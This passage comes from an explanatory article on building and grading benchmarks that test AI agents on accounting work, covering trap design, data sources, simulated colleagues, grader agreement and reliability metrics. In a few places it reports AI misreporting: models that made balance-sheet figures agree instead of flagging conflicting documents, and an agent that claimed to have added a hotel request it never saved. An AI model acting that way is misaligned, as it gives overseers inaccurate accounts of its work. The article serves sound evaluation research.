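| A full year's insurance expensed in January | The policy on spreading premiums over the year | The January correction and every later insurance balance |

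The details in the middle column keep the traps fair. For example, if neither accrual policy had a date, an accountant couldn't tell which one applied, and the task would have no right answer.

The last column is easy to neglect. If another task asks for the total of all March accruals, and the drive also contains an $8,000 cleaning bill, a model that uses the old threshold will leave out both bills and fail two tasks because of one mistake. The author may accept this, but should know about it before counting the two failures as separate evidence.

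Reviewers also need the register so that they can tell intended conflicts from mistakes in the test. If they correct a conflict listed in the register, they destroy a task.

In the Whitfield case, the grade depends partly on whether the model catches the trap. One of the task's 24 criteria requires the model to identify the misclassified lawyers' fees as a problem, and another requires it to state their total. A model that notices the error but adds up the wrong lines can therefore still get credit for noticing it.

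### How much accounting software to build

Benchek and colleagues gave their agents 91 tools for handling files, email, code and accounting software. The accounting tools are lightweight versions of common operations. A script checked that each company's data fitted the format the software required, so that a model wouldn't fail a task because the ledger didn't load.

The software only needs to be as realistic as the grading requires. The judge in APEX-Accounting receives only the model's final message, even when the task is to enter data, so a model could describe the right journal entry but post the wrong one, or none, without losing points.

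To test posting, an author has to inspect the books afterwards. The software should also behave like real accounting software in the ways that matter, for example by rejecting an entry whose debits and credits don't match or one dated in a month the company has already closed. Each of these features takes time to build and can itself cause failures, as two badly described tools did in TreasuryQA Bench.

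### Expert review and the fresh solve

Besides running the script, the APEX-Accounting team checked each world in three other ways. A program looked for blatant contradictions, and several experts read all the files for realism and consistency. Then three to five experts each completed a handful of tasks, which revealed contradictions and missing data.

Doing the tasks can reveal problems that reading the files does not. A reviewer who finds every document about the legal bill plausible may not notice that the lawyers' charges for the last week of March are missing until they try to calculate that month's accrual.

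Every task also went through an expert's review and an automated check. The project team audited the tasks that failed the automated check and reread about 5% of the approved ones.

In the most demanding check, the fresh solve described earlier, experts disagreed with the official answer on one of 20 tasks (5%) and 3 of 276 criteria (1.1%). The rate by task is more useful to someone building a test, because three disagreements in one task may have a single cause.

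Twenty tasks is a small sample for this purpose. If 8 of the 160 tasks had a flaw, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about a third of the time. The team would have to sample about 50 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. When experts have little time, they could sensibly start with tasks where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a test of office work among simulated colleagues, used two further checks. The first required each grading criterion to cite a place in the simulated company where the agent could have learned what was expected. This guards against marking an agent down for lacking information that was not available to it.

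Second, the team prepared one correct solution to each task and about seven deliberately wrong ones. The correct solution had to pass every criterion, and each wrong one had to fail the criteria written to catch it. For the legal bill, the wrong solutions might book the whole $18,400 in March, book the $14,200 in April, or skip the accrual under the old threshold. If the solution that books $18,400 passes, the criterion for the amount is too loose.

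### Real spreadsheets

An author can use real records instead of inventing them. The largest public source is Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001 and left behind about 15,000 spreadsheets and 500,000 emails. *FINCH* (2025) combines these with files from other companies, governments and international bodies in 172 pieces of finance and accounting work.

The team found the work in three ways. In the first, GPT-5 searched Enron's emails for messages that stated a business goal and had spreadsheets attached. Ideally, the attachments included both the original file and the corrected one, so the request, the input and the answer were all real. Such cases were rare, and more often some files were missing and the annotators had to adapt others or create them.

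The second method was to compare successive versions of a spreadsheet. GPT-5 described what had changed, and experts decided whether the changes formed a coherent piece of work or were incidental edits. In the third method, experts started with a finished report or model and wrote instructions and input files that could have led to it.

These tasks use authentic spreadsheets, but much of the context is supplied in advance. The annotators rewrote conversational emails as precise instructions and edited files so that the answer contained only the requested changes. The model also receives the input files with the instruction.

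The files themselves make the tasks realistic. The median task covers about 15,000 spreadsheet cells and the largest 3.7 million, and one task involves 91 sheets. Many spreadsheets have merged cells, nested headings and stray blank rows. Few people inventing files for a test would think to include all this or have the patience to do it.

GPT 5.1 Pro, one of the leading models in December 2025, passed 38.4% of the tasks. It passed 44.3% of those with one or two steps and 23.5% of those with more. These figures are a year old, and they can't show how much the clutter in the files lowered the score. An author could measure that by running the same tasks on tidied copies.

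Using real files didn't save much work either. Annotation took more than 700 hours, or about four hours per task, and roughly 40% of the tasks needed at least one round of revision.

Using real files can also make the right answer less certain. An annotator who infers an analyst's purpose from two versions of a spreadsheet may guess wrong, and the analyst may have made a mistake in the later version. Only two of the five experts who created and reviewed the tasks had a background in finance.

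Enron's files have been public for about two decades, so a model may have seen the corrected spreadsheet during training. The annotators' edits offer some protection. Running the tasks without the attachments, as Databricks did with the Treasury bulletins, would also help by showing how many a model can solve from memory.

### One company's books for a year

Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, used a real business's books for AccountingBench. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, AccountingBench tests whether popular models can close the books, based on one year of the business's finances. According to Benchek and colleagues, the business is a software company, and the test compares the models with a human accountant.

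When a model works through several months in a row, its early mistakes carry forward. Suppose a model posts the full legal bill in April but forgets to reverse the March accrual, and the company pays the law firm in May. Leaving aside the telephone discount, the ledger would show these amounts owed to the firm:

| Month-end | Correct balance | Balance without the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| March | $14,200 | $14,200 |
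| April | $18,400 | $32,600 |
| May | $0 | $14,200 |
| December | $0 | $14,200 |

One mistake in April makes the balance wrong at nine month-ends. A score based on monthly balances would count that mistake nine times, even if the model did everything else correctly.

Errors work this way in a real accounts department, and the model has a chance to catch them. An accountant who reconciled the account in May would ask why it still showed $14,200 owed to a firm the company had just paid. APEX-Accounting can include someone else's old error in its files, but it can't test whether a model finds its own error a month later, because each company's records stop at one month-end.

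To separate old errors from new ones, an author can run the year twice, once with the model continuing from its own books and once with it starting each month from correct ones. If 75% of balances are right in the first run and 90% in the second, carried-over errors lower the score by about 15 percentage points.

A single company is a narrow sample, and the test can treat its accountant's choices as the only correct answers. Suppose the accountant expensed a new engine for the company's van but the model recorded it as an asset. The model's books would differ from the accountant's every month while it spread the cost, so a defensible choice would look like a growing error.

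### Documents generated from rules

In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) took nearly the opposite approach. People wrote the business scenarios, accounting policies, tax rules and document formats. A program then combined these into bundles of invoices, contracts, bank statements and irrelevant papers, each bundle covering one period for an invented business. The model is given a bundle, the opening balances and a list of accounts, and has to produce journal entries that cite their documents, followed by a balance sheet.

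The program computes the right answer by applying the expected entries in order to the opening balances. If the company owes its suppliers $52,000 before the legal bill, the March entry adds $14,200 and brings the total to $66,200.

The program can also replay the model's own entries to find where a wrong balance sheet came from. If a model writes the correct entry but still reports $52,000, it recorded the bill correctly and made its mistake in the total. This happened often. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet for 47.3% of the bundles, but it reported the right one for only 6.7%. The best of the six models reported the right balance sheet for 46%.

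Even entries with the correct accounts and amount can cite the wrong documents. On a smaller set of bundles, 52% of such entries did.

Of the 710 bundles in the test, 230 contain one of 23 kinds of deliberate contradiction. The program first builds a consistent bundle and then changes something, such as the total on an invoice, so that the documents can't all be true. Because the program made the change, the team knows that the contradiction is there. The model should identify the problem and decline to produce a balance sheet.

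In one experiment, Tumpati and colleagues told models where their reported balance sheet differed from the replayed one and let them revise it. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families, but the smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictions. The feedback may have led them to make the figures agree instead of reporting that the documents conflicted.

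The answers are certain to be correct only under the rules the team wrote. A certified accountant checked 143 bundles and rejected none, which is good evidence that the rules make sense, but not that they cover what happens in an office. Tumpati and colleagues acknowledge that real accounting has messier layouts, missing evidence and more choices of policy. They present the test as a minimum, since a model that can't reconcile clean documents is unlikely to handle real ones.

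The program can also generate new bundles on demand, so memorised answers are of little use. But the team has released the program, and a laboratory could train a model on thousands of its bundles. That model might learn to recognise the 23 kinds of contradiction without getting any better at noticing other kinds.

### Choosing between the sources

| Source of records | Realism | Privacy | Leakage into training data | Certainty of the answer |
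|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published company files (FINCH) | Authentic clutter, edited tasks | Already public | High risk | Moderate, since annotators infer the purpose |
| One firm's own books (AccountingBench) | A real year of connected months | Needs the firm's consent | Low if the books stay private | Depends on one accountant's choices |
| Invented companies (APEX-Accounting) | Limited to what the experts include | No real people or firms | Low while the tasks stay private | High after a fresh solve, but not complete |
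| Generated documents (FinBalance) | Limited to what the rules allow | No real people or firms | Low for answers, higher for patterns | Exact under the stated rules |

Whether to use real or generated documents depends on what the test is for. A software firm that wants to know whether its product can handle old spreadsheets needs real ones, and can accept some doubt about the correct answers. A researcher who wants to compare how often two models miss a contradiction would do better with generated documents.

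A test's author can also combine sources. A program could generate eleven months of routine invoices whose totals have to agree, and accountants could then write the twenty or so documents that call for judgement. Or a company could keep the structure of its own files and replace the names and amounts, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues did when they anonymised a real company's documents. Changing an amount without changing the totals that include it would introduce an unintended error.

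### Adding time and colleagues

In APEX-Accounting, nothing happens while the model works, whereas in an office new bills and requests keep arriving. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents in 56 simulated companies, each covering a nine-hour working day. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It handles routine duties alongside a project across departments, parts of which only colleagues can complete.

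The agent solves a day only if it completes everything required and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. Because one missed duty fails the whole day, these figures don't show how much of the work the other models finished.

Facts and rules can change during the simulation, which makes the test harder to build. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a simulated workplace in which events have dates of validity. A program can use these dates to establish what was true on any day, then compute the expected result from the records and rules. A rule such as the University of Alabama's changing accrual threshold needs dates of this kind.

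Simulated time also has to pass at the same rate for every model. In CoworkerBench, each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, however long the model actually runs, so being slow doesn't make a model miss a deadline. The drawback is that reading a long contract takes no more simulated time than glancing at an email.

In one CoworkerBench task, the agent plays a financial analyst who must finish a presentation by 16:00. The head of marketing wants the analyst to say that a figure on the company's dashboard is wrong before she writes to the chief executive at 10:00. She outranks the analyst but has no authority to order the change. The colleague who knows how the company calculates the figure is in a meeting until 11:00. He then explains that the figure is right. The agent fails if it gives in at 9:45 and answers "Most likely yes".

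His explanation doesn't arrive until 11:00, so the agent has to admit that it doesn't know yet and withstand pressure from someone senior. If the files had included the explanation from the start, the task would have tested only whether the agent could read it.

In this test, the 20 configurations (models at various levels of reasoning effort) passed on average 92.8% of the criteria that an agent could meet alone with what it had, but only 69.7% of those that depended on its relationship to other people, such as whose approval it needed. The paper's lead author works at Mercor, which has an interest in showing that such tasks are hard, but the gap appeared in every configuration.

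A model can have colleagues to ask and still not get the information it needs. In *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a test of software work with 26 simulated colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When two other models received all the requirements in advance, their pass rate on the software tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more of the assignments, so they also had trouble using all of the information.

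### Making simulated colleagues answer consistently

The simplest way to simulate a colleague is to write their lines in advance. Every agent that asks the in-house lawyer about the bill then gets the same sentence. Barres and colleagues report that ORGWorld uses authored scripts of this general kind. A script is predictable but can't answer every question an agent might ask.

In CoworkerBench, a language model plays each colleague, and the builders control what it knows and when it acts. Applied to the in-house lawyer, their method would work roughly like this:

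| Part | Who sees it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The simulated lawyer | Handles the company's outside law firms and writes short emails |
| Instructions | The simulated lawyer | If someone asks whether the March amount is final, mention the $3,000 discount |
| Rules | Only those checking the run | Never mentions the discount unless asked, and never gives another figure |
| Scheduled message | The simulated lawyer, at a set time | At 14:00, asks when the March figures will be ready |

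The simulated lawyer's instructions have to define what counts as asking about the discount. "Is $14,200 the final amount for March?" clearly counts, and "Do you have any other bills?" doesn't. "Does everything look right to you?" is harder to classify. Unless the author decides such cases in advance, the lawyer may reveal the discount to one model and withhold it from another that asked the same question.

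Separate software gives each colleague a turn only when something the agent has done reaches them or when the schedule calls for it. About a third of the messages that colleagues initiate have fixed wording, so in the dashboard task the head of marketing presses every agent in the same words. If a scheduled event doesn't happen as written, the team discards the run.

The simulated lawyer might still make the task too easy by volunteering the discount, or unfair by withholding it from an agent that asked properly. It might invent a second discount, which would change the correct answer. It might also prepare the journal entry itself if the agent asks, so the prompt in CoworkerBench forbids colleagues from doing the agent's whole task.

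To measure this, Barres et al. had a model compare the simulated colleagues' behaviour with their hidden rules. In 23 of 798 graded runs (2.9%), a colleague broke a rule in a way that could have affected the result. Excluding those runs changed no agent's score by more than 0.6 percentage points. The researchers also repeated 30 tasks with three different models playing the colleagues and found no significant change in the scores of the three agents they tested.

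These checks show that the simulated colleagues mostly do what the team intended, but not that they behave like real people. The team concedes that they may be more cooperative or patient than humans. All three models that played them could share that fault, so swapping one for another might not reveal it. Having a real lawyer answer the agents' questions in a few runs would test realism better.

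### What happens when only the hardest tasks survive

Benchek and colleagues wrote 599 candidate tasks for APEX-Accounting, but leading models scored consistently high on them, which made the models hard to tell apart. They therefore took only the worlds with at least 16 approved tasks and ranked them by how badly three models did on the 16 hardest tasks in each. The ten hardest worlds became the benchmark, and the eleventh became a public sample.

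The selection was reasonable for comparing models, but it means that the scores don't describe average accounting work. The best model met 56.4% of the criteria on the 160 tasks that remained. If it had averaged S percent on the other 439, its score on the whole pool would be:

(160 × 56.4 + 439 × S) ÷ 599

If S were 85, for illustration, the result would be about 77%, and the same model would look much more capable.

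The public sample gives a hint of the effect. It comes from the easiest of the eleven worlds, and the nine models scored about 6 points higher on it on average. But the sample has only ten tasks, and even that world is among the hardest the team built.

Even the full pool of tasks wouldn't represent an ordinary month. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* states that accountants set out to create challenging tasks. To estimate how much of a department's work a model can do, a test's author should start from a record of what the staff did over several weeks, draw tasks from it at random, and weight each task by the time it takes.

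Choosing tasks on which a model scored low can also be unfair to that model, because some of the low scores are due to chance. Running the model again on the chosen tasks corrects for this, but the tasks will still over-represent weaknesses peculiar to that model.

Benchek and colleagues point out that successors to two of the three filtering models finished first and third, so using a model as a filter doesn't prevent others in its family from ranking well. This is a fair point about the families, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking was fair to Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro themselves. The team used both for filtering, Gemini in a preview version, and then ranked them against models it hadn't used that way.

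Such filtering is common. For CoworkerBench, AI agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and researchers accepted 100. On each accepted task, at least one of four models had failed at least once.

Benchmarks also change after publication. Mercor's web page lists 100 tasks and a top score of 71.5%, while the paper describes 160 tasks. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore give the benchmark's version and explain how the authors chose the tasks.

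### A builder's checklist

- Write the specification and trap register before the files, and list every task that each trap affects. Otherwise one outdated policy can change answers in tasks that have nothing to do with it.
- Add ordinary files that no task needs, or a model may guess that an odd addendum matters because it is there.
- Run one correct solution and several wrong ones through the grading. A criterion that accepts $18,400 for the March accrual won't catch the mistake it was written for.
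- Have accountants who have never seen the tasks solve a sample of them. In APEX-Accounting, this revealed a disputed answer that all the earlier reviews had let through.
- If posting entries is part of the job, inspect the books as well as the model's message, which can describe an entry the model never made.
- With public records, try the tasks without the files first. A model may remember a corrected Enron spreadsheet.
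- If the test runs for several months, repeat it with correct books at the start of each month, so that one forgotten reversal doesn't look like nine separate errors.
- Define what a simulated colleague reveals and which questions count as asking. Discard runs in which the colleague gives away the discount or invents a new one.
- Keep the easier tasks and report the score on them too, because the hardest 160 of 599 say little about an ordinary month.

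## Grading the work and reporting how reliable it is

Suppose a model finishes the accrual for the late legal bill and reports that it made an entry dated 31 March, debiting legal expense and crediting accounts payable for $14,200. Whether this counts as a success depends on what the grader examines.

### Four ways to grade one journal entry

| Method | What the grader checks | An error it can miss |
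|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | The reply gives $14,200 | The model never posted the entry |
| Rubric | The reply gives the amount, the date and both accounts, one criterion each | Anything that no criterion mentions |
| Preference | The reply is better than an accountant's | Both replies use the wrong amount |
| Final state | The ledger contains the entry and nothing else has changed | The message to the manager is misleading |

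A program can check an exact figure with little effort and in the same way every time. The test's author mainly has to decide how much error to allow. The program in TreasuryQA Bench, the test on scanned federal accounts, allows about a dollar for rounding in dollar answers and a small fraction of a percent in others. For each question, Tambi and colleagues listed plausible wrong answers, such as a misread digit or the figure for the next year, and kept the accepted range narrow enough to exclude them. On the $6.7 billion answer for the unemployment trust fund, a 1% tolerance would have allowed an error of $67 million, enough to accept every wrong number that agents gave.

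A rubric gives credit for parts of a task, but the percentage of criteria met does not measure how much of the job was done. In the Whitfield case, the model missed the error the task was built around and still met 46% of the criteria. Three of the criteria that Mercor has published for this task cover only two balances and the difference between them, all of which are zero, and each counts as much as finding the error.

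Rubrics also need a rule against hedging. A reply that offers both $14,200 and $18,400 as possible amounts contains the right figure, so a lenient grader could accept it. The judge on the current APEX-Accounting leaderboard penalises answers like this.

In preference grading, which GDPval uses, a grader compares two pieces of work and chooses the better one. This suits work that can be good in many ways, such as a memo to the board. But the grade is only relative, so if the accountant and the model both book $18,400 in March, the grader may choose the one with the better layout.

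Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* shows why graders need to check the records as well as the agent's reply. In its example, a customer asks for a quiet hotel room, and the agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request. The conversation looks successful, but the special requests field is still empty. ThinkingBox, the software described there, compares the database after each attempt with the expected one, so it also detects changes that nobody asked for. It mostly ignores the order of the agent's steps, because an agent may reasonably open the support ticket before or after the booking. In accounting the order sometimes matters, for instance when a manager has to approve an entry before anyone posts it.

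Some requirements can't be checked by looking at a database. For example, the agent should tell the hotel guest that the quiet room isn't guaranteed, and it could word this in many ways. ThinkingBox uses a model judge to check that one requirement and code to check the rest. For the legal bill, code could check the ledger, and a model judge could check whether the message describes the amount as unconfirmed.

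*GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper* (Kurkiewicz, 2026) describes a test in which the model entered 59 transactions from a small British company's books into accounting software. The grading checked six criteria for each transaction. The resulting value-added tax (VAT) return was within 7 pence of the one people had prepared. Checking individual transactions matters because errors that cancel out, or that don't affect the tax, would leave the total looking right. The test covered a single quarter at one company and came from that company itself. The model was also given the invoices, along with notes explaining anything the paperwork left unclear, whereas the company's staff had to find the invoices and work out the circumstances themselves.

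### What the rubric gives away

Two of the rubric criteria in the Whitfield task name the misclassified lawyers' fees and give their total. A model that read these criteria before starting would not need to find the addendum or work out what it meant, so a visible rubric is the most complete form of pre-packaged context.

The models tested in APEX-Accounting don't see the rubrics, but information about the answers can leak by accident. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated tax records for imaginary Brazilian companies, planted errors in them and asked agents to find the errors. In the first version, a file that the agents could open contained information about the kinds of error planted. Agents had read this file in most of the attempts that the team later checked, and the team now treats those results as exploratory.

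A later version had a subtler leak. The selection of scanned documents in a company's files could hint at whether they contained an error. With noisy scans, an agent that could see the page images did better than a simple program that extracted their text and applied rules to it. When the team regenerated the companies without the hint, the agent's advantage disappeared.

A rubric can also affect how much the prompt gives away. Benchek and colleagues let criteria grade only what the prompt requests. The Whitfield rubric gives credit for finding a wrongly expensed cost, so the prompt has to mention the issue. The prompt includes an instruction to verify whether costs that should be advances "were capitalized". An accountant asked only to reconcile the advances would have had to think of that check.

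Under the rule, the author can't reward a model for noticing problems such as the law firm's new bank details. Noticing them earns nothing unless the prompt mentions them, in which case the model no longer has to notice them itself.

One solution is to end every prompt in the test with the same general request, such as "tell me about anything else that needs attention". A criterion about the bank details is then fair, and the model still isn't told where to look. Tasks with nothing wrong must include the request too, because otherwise its presence would hint that something is wrong.

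### How often graders agree

To choose a judge for APEX-Accounting, Benchek and colleagues had three experts grade 120 attempts by three models on a total of 1,687 criteria. They treated the experts' majority vote as correct. The model judge they chose, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed with the majority on 97.1% of the criteria. It wrongly gave credit on 28 criteria and wrongly refused it on 21.

Any two of the experts agreed on an average of 92.8% of criteria. The judge was compared with the experts' majority vote, which removes some individual mistakes, so exceeding 92.8% doesn't make it better than an expert. All three experts agreed on 89.2% of the criteria, and two of the three were in the majority on the rest, so the average expert matched the majority on 89.2 + (10.8 × ⅔), or 96.4%. This figure slightly overstates the experts' reliability, because their own votes are part of the majority.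 The judge is roughly as reliable as one expert.

Agreement was much lower in GDPval. Its automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Choosing the better of two reports leaves more room for taste than deciding whether a reply gives a specific total.

Some agreement happens by chance, and a statistic called kappa corrects for this:

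kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If yes and no answers are about equally common, chance agreement is about 50%, and the APEX-Accounting experts' 92.8% agreement gives a kappa of (0.928 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.86. If chance agreement in GDPval was also about 50%, kappa was about 0.42 for its experts and 0.32 for its automated grader. A single comparison by a GDPval expert or the grader is weak evidence, but hundreds together can still show which model people prefer.

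A high rate of agreement can also hide errors in the cases that matter most. The model judge in TreasuryQA Bench passed 32 wrong answers, most of them one digit off, even though it had the correct answers to compare them with. If the judge graded all 2,100 attempts by the ten agents, 32 mistakes would be an error rate of 1.5%, lower than that of the APEX-Accounting judge. But the purpose of the test is to tell $6,679,296,407.45 from $6,679,298,407.45, so Tambi and colleagues were right to grade with a program instead.

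A judge's errors can favour one model over another. The APEX-Accounting judge agreed with the experts on 98.0% of criteria for Claude Fable 5's work and 98.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but only 94.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol's. The detailed figures show that it credited Sol with about 5% more criteria than the experts did. If it did the same throughout the test, Sol's score of 51.5% should be nearer 49%. Benchek and colleagues see no sign that the judge inflated particular models' scores, and think its errors are unlikely to affect the ranking. They may be right, since the sample contains only 40 attempts by Sol, but it would be unwise to rely on a gap of two or three points between models.

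Grading errors matter more when a model has to meet every criterion to pass. The judge rejected 2.6% of the criteria that the experts accepted, and half of the tasks have ten or more criteria. If the judge's errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with ten criteria would pass with a probability of 0.974¹⁰, or 77%. Eight perfect answers to that task would all pass with a probability of 0.974⁸⁰, or 12%.

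The real effect is probably smaller, because errors tend to cluster on ambiguous criteria and an expert-quality answer may be easier to grade than the mixed ones in the sample. Wrongly credited criteria also raise the score instead of lowering it. Still, an author who publishes all-or-nothing scores should have an accountant recheck the attempts that failed by a single criterion. Combining judges may also help, since a vote among three openly available models raised agreement with the experts from 97.1% to 98.1%.

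A program is the best grader for a number or a ledger with one right answer. A model judge is adequate for checking a specific point in a written reply, once the test's author has compared its grades with experts' grades on similar replies, including some that are almost right. Those replies should be ones that weren't used to tune the judge's instructions. Where quality depends on the whole document, several experts should compare each pair of documents. An automated preference grader as accurate as GDPval's can track progress over many tasks, but nobody should use it to decide whether one set of accounts is right.

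### Mean criteria met, Pass@k and Pass^k

In this invented example, a model attempts four tasks three times each. Every task has ten criteria, and the table shows how many the model met.

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal accrual | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bank reconciliation | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Insurance schedule | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Budget comparison | 3 | 10 | 4 |

The model met 102 of 120 criteria, so its mean score is 85%. If a pass requires all ten criteria, 6 of the 12 attempts passed, so Pass@1 is 50%. Pass@k is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts. It solved three of the four tasks at least once in three attempts, so Pass@3 is 75%. Pass^k is the share of tasks it solves in all k attempts. It solved only the legal accrual task all three times, so Pass^3 is 25%.

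Researchers can also calculate these measures for fewer attempts than they ran. If a model passes c of n attempts at a task, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a (zero if b is larger than a), then for that task:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Two of the three attempts at the bank reconciliation passed. All three possible pairs of attempts include at least one pass, so Pass@2 is 1, and one of those pairs consists of two passes, so Pass^2 is ⅓. Averaged over the four tasks, Pass@2 is 67% and Pass^2 is 33%.

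Pass@k is useful to a company only if the company can tell which attempt was right. A program can reject journal entries that don't balance, but it would miss an accrual that balances and uses an outdated threshold. For entries that go into the books without review, Pass^k is the better measure.

### The scores on APEX-Accounting

Benchek and colleagues ran each of nine models eight times on every task. The table gives the top four models' results as percentages. The mean score uses three of the eight attempts.

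| Model | Criteria met | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4 | 9.5 | 20.1 | 1.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6 | 7.7 | 21.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0 | 4.1 | 13.7 | 0.7 |

Fable met the most criteria, Muse Spark solved the most tasks at least once, and Sol had the most tasks that it solved on every attempt. Sol's lead is only about one task, since its 2.6% represents about four tasks and Fable's 1.9% about three.

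Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, report that at least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of the tasks, but that 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model. The tasks were deliberately hard, but a single faulty criterion also makes a task impossible to pass, while lowering the mean score for a typical task by only a few points. The fresh solve found a disputed answer in one of 20 tasks, so faulty criteria could explain a few of the unsolved tasks, but probably not most.

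Schedules and accruals, which include work like the legal bill, were the hardest category. Fable met 51.0% of the criteria there and 59.4% in reconciliation.

Scores have risen since the summer. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon first in November 2026 with 71.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 70.4%. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the scores do not reliably rank the three models.

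Better models probably account for much of the rise from 56.4%, but the test has changed too. It now has fewer tasks, and the leaderboard averages four attempts instead of three. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the same model on both versions. Mercor adds that even the best models fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try.

Consistency can be much higher on other office work. In a related test covering banking, law and consulting, Mercor (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts, more than any other model. Other models with a similar Pass@1 solved more tasks at least once.

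Models sometimes searched messy messages and worked out what they needed in one attempt, then didn't look for it at all in the next. How readily a model looked for clarifying information was one of the main reasons its scores varied. A test that attaches the relevant messages removes this source of variation, so it will probably make a model look more dependable than it would be in an office.

### What the budget and the harness change

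The same model can rank first or last depending on its budget. Benchek and colleagues ran five models on all the tasks with budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. The table shows the percentage of criteria that the top two models met, calculated from the reported gains.

| Budget per task | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 11.8 | 47.2 |
| $5 | 42.2 | 51.3 |
| $10 | 48.5 | 51.8 |
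| $50 | 55.2 | 51.9 |

The difference at $1 comes largely from prices. The team converted each budget into tokens on the assumption that 90% would be input and 10% output:

tokens = budget ÷ (0.9 × input price + 0.1 × output price)

Fable costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, an average of $14 per million, so a dollar buys about 71,000 tokens, compared with about 645,000 from Muse Spark. A typical task requires six or seven files, and Fable could run out of tokens before reading them and writing an answer. With a one-dollar budget, it scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks.

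At $50, Fable spent an average of $32.36 per attempt and Muse Spark spent $5.25, and their scores were less than 4 points apart. A company might reasonably prefer the cheaper model, or run it several times and compare the answers.

Within any one token budget, however, the attempts that used more tokens tended to score lower. Hard tasks use more tokens and also earn lower scores, so this doesn't mean that using more tokens makes the work worse. Running the same tasks at every budget avoids this problem by keeping difficulty the same. But a larger budget doesn't always help. Three models did slightly worse with unlimited tokens than with a visible limit of 5 million, perhaps because the limit led them to settle on an answer.

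Changing the harness had little effect on most models. The second harness, built to resemble Ramp's, blocked repeated identical requests and let a model delegate reading to copies of itself. Scores rose by an average of 1.2 points across eight models, but by only 0.3 points when Grok 4.5 was excluded. Grok gained 7.5 points and overtook GLM 5.2. Fable delegated work in 89% of its attempts, and its score fell by 0.8 points.

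Harnesses may still matter in accounting. Kern and colleagues point out that the comparison didn't include the accounting skills, memory and controls of Ramp's actual product.

An average is also a poor guide to any one model's result, since Grok gained 7.5 points and Muse Spark lost about 3. A published score therefore needs to come with the model, the harness, the spending limit, the version of the test and the number of attempts. If two scores differ in any of these besides the model, that difference alone could explain a gap of a few points.

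### Twenty attempts at every task

ThinkingBox provides better evidence about consistency, because it checks the final records and repeats every task 20 times. Its 507 tasks, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), cover online shopping, hotel bookings, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. They resemble clerical work, though none is bookkeeping. The agent has to ask a simulated customer or employee for missing details, follow a written policy and update the right records without changing others.

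| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass^20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but the number of tasks solved in all 20 attempts is nearly twice as high for Opus. The average alone doesn't show this difference in reliability.

According to Microsoft, GPT-5.4 passed all 20 attempts at 128 tasks, failed all 20 at 45, and had mixed results on the other 334, about two-thirds of the total. If it had the same 65% chance of passing each task, it would have passed all 20 attempts on only about 0.02% of them. It can therefore do some kinds of work dependably, and a company would want to find out which kinds before deciding what to check.

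Passing 20 out of 20 attempts doesn't prove that a model never fails. A model that succeeds 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 20, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. A model that succeeds only 69% of the time has about the same chance of passing eight out of eight. Showing that a model makes fewer than one mistake in a hundred attempts takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

In about 80% of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues categorized, the agent had trouble with a tool, such as a search that found nothing or a request that the software rejected, and didn't recover. The failure analysis of APEX-Accounting attributed no failures to tools. The two studies define their categories differently, and ThinkingBox requires the agent to change records successfully, while APEX-Accounting grades only a message.

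In another 10% of failures on average, the agent successfully made a change but left the records wrong. These failures might be the most troublesome in an accounts department, because the software would not show that anything had gone wrong.

### Pricing the errors

All the scores so far count errors without considering how serious they are. If a clerk records a box of paper under marketing instead of office supplies, profit is unchanged because both are expenses, the tax is usually the same, and the correction takes a few minutes. Leaving a sales invoice out of the books can lead to a fine. On a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, a model that miscodes five boxes of paper scores 75%, and one that only omits the invoice scores 95%.

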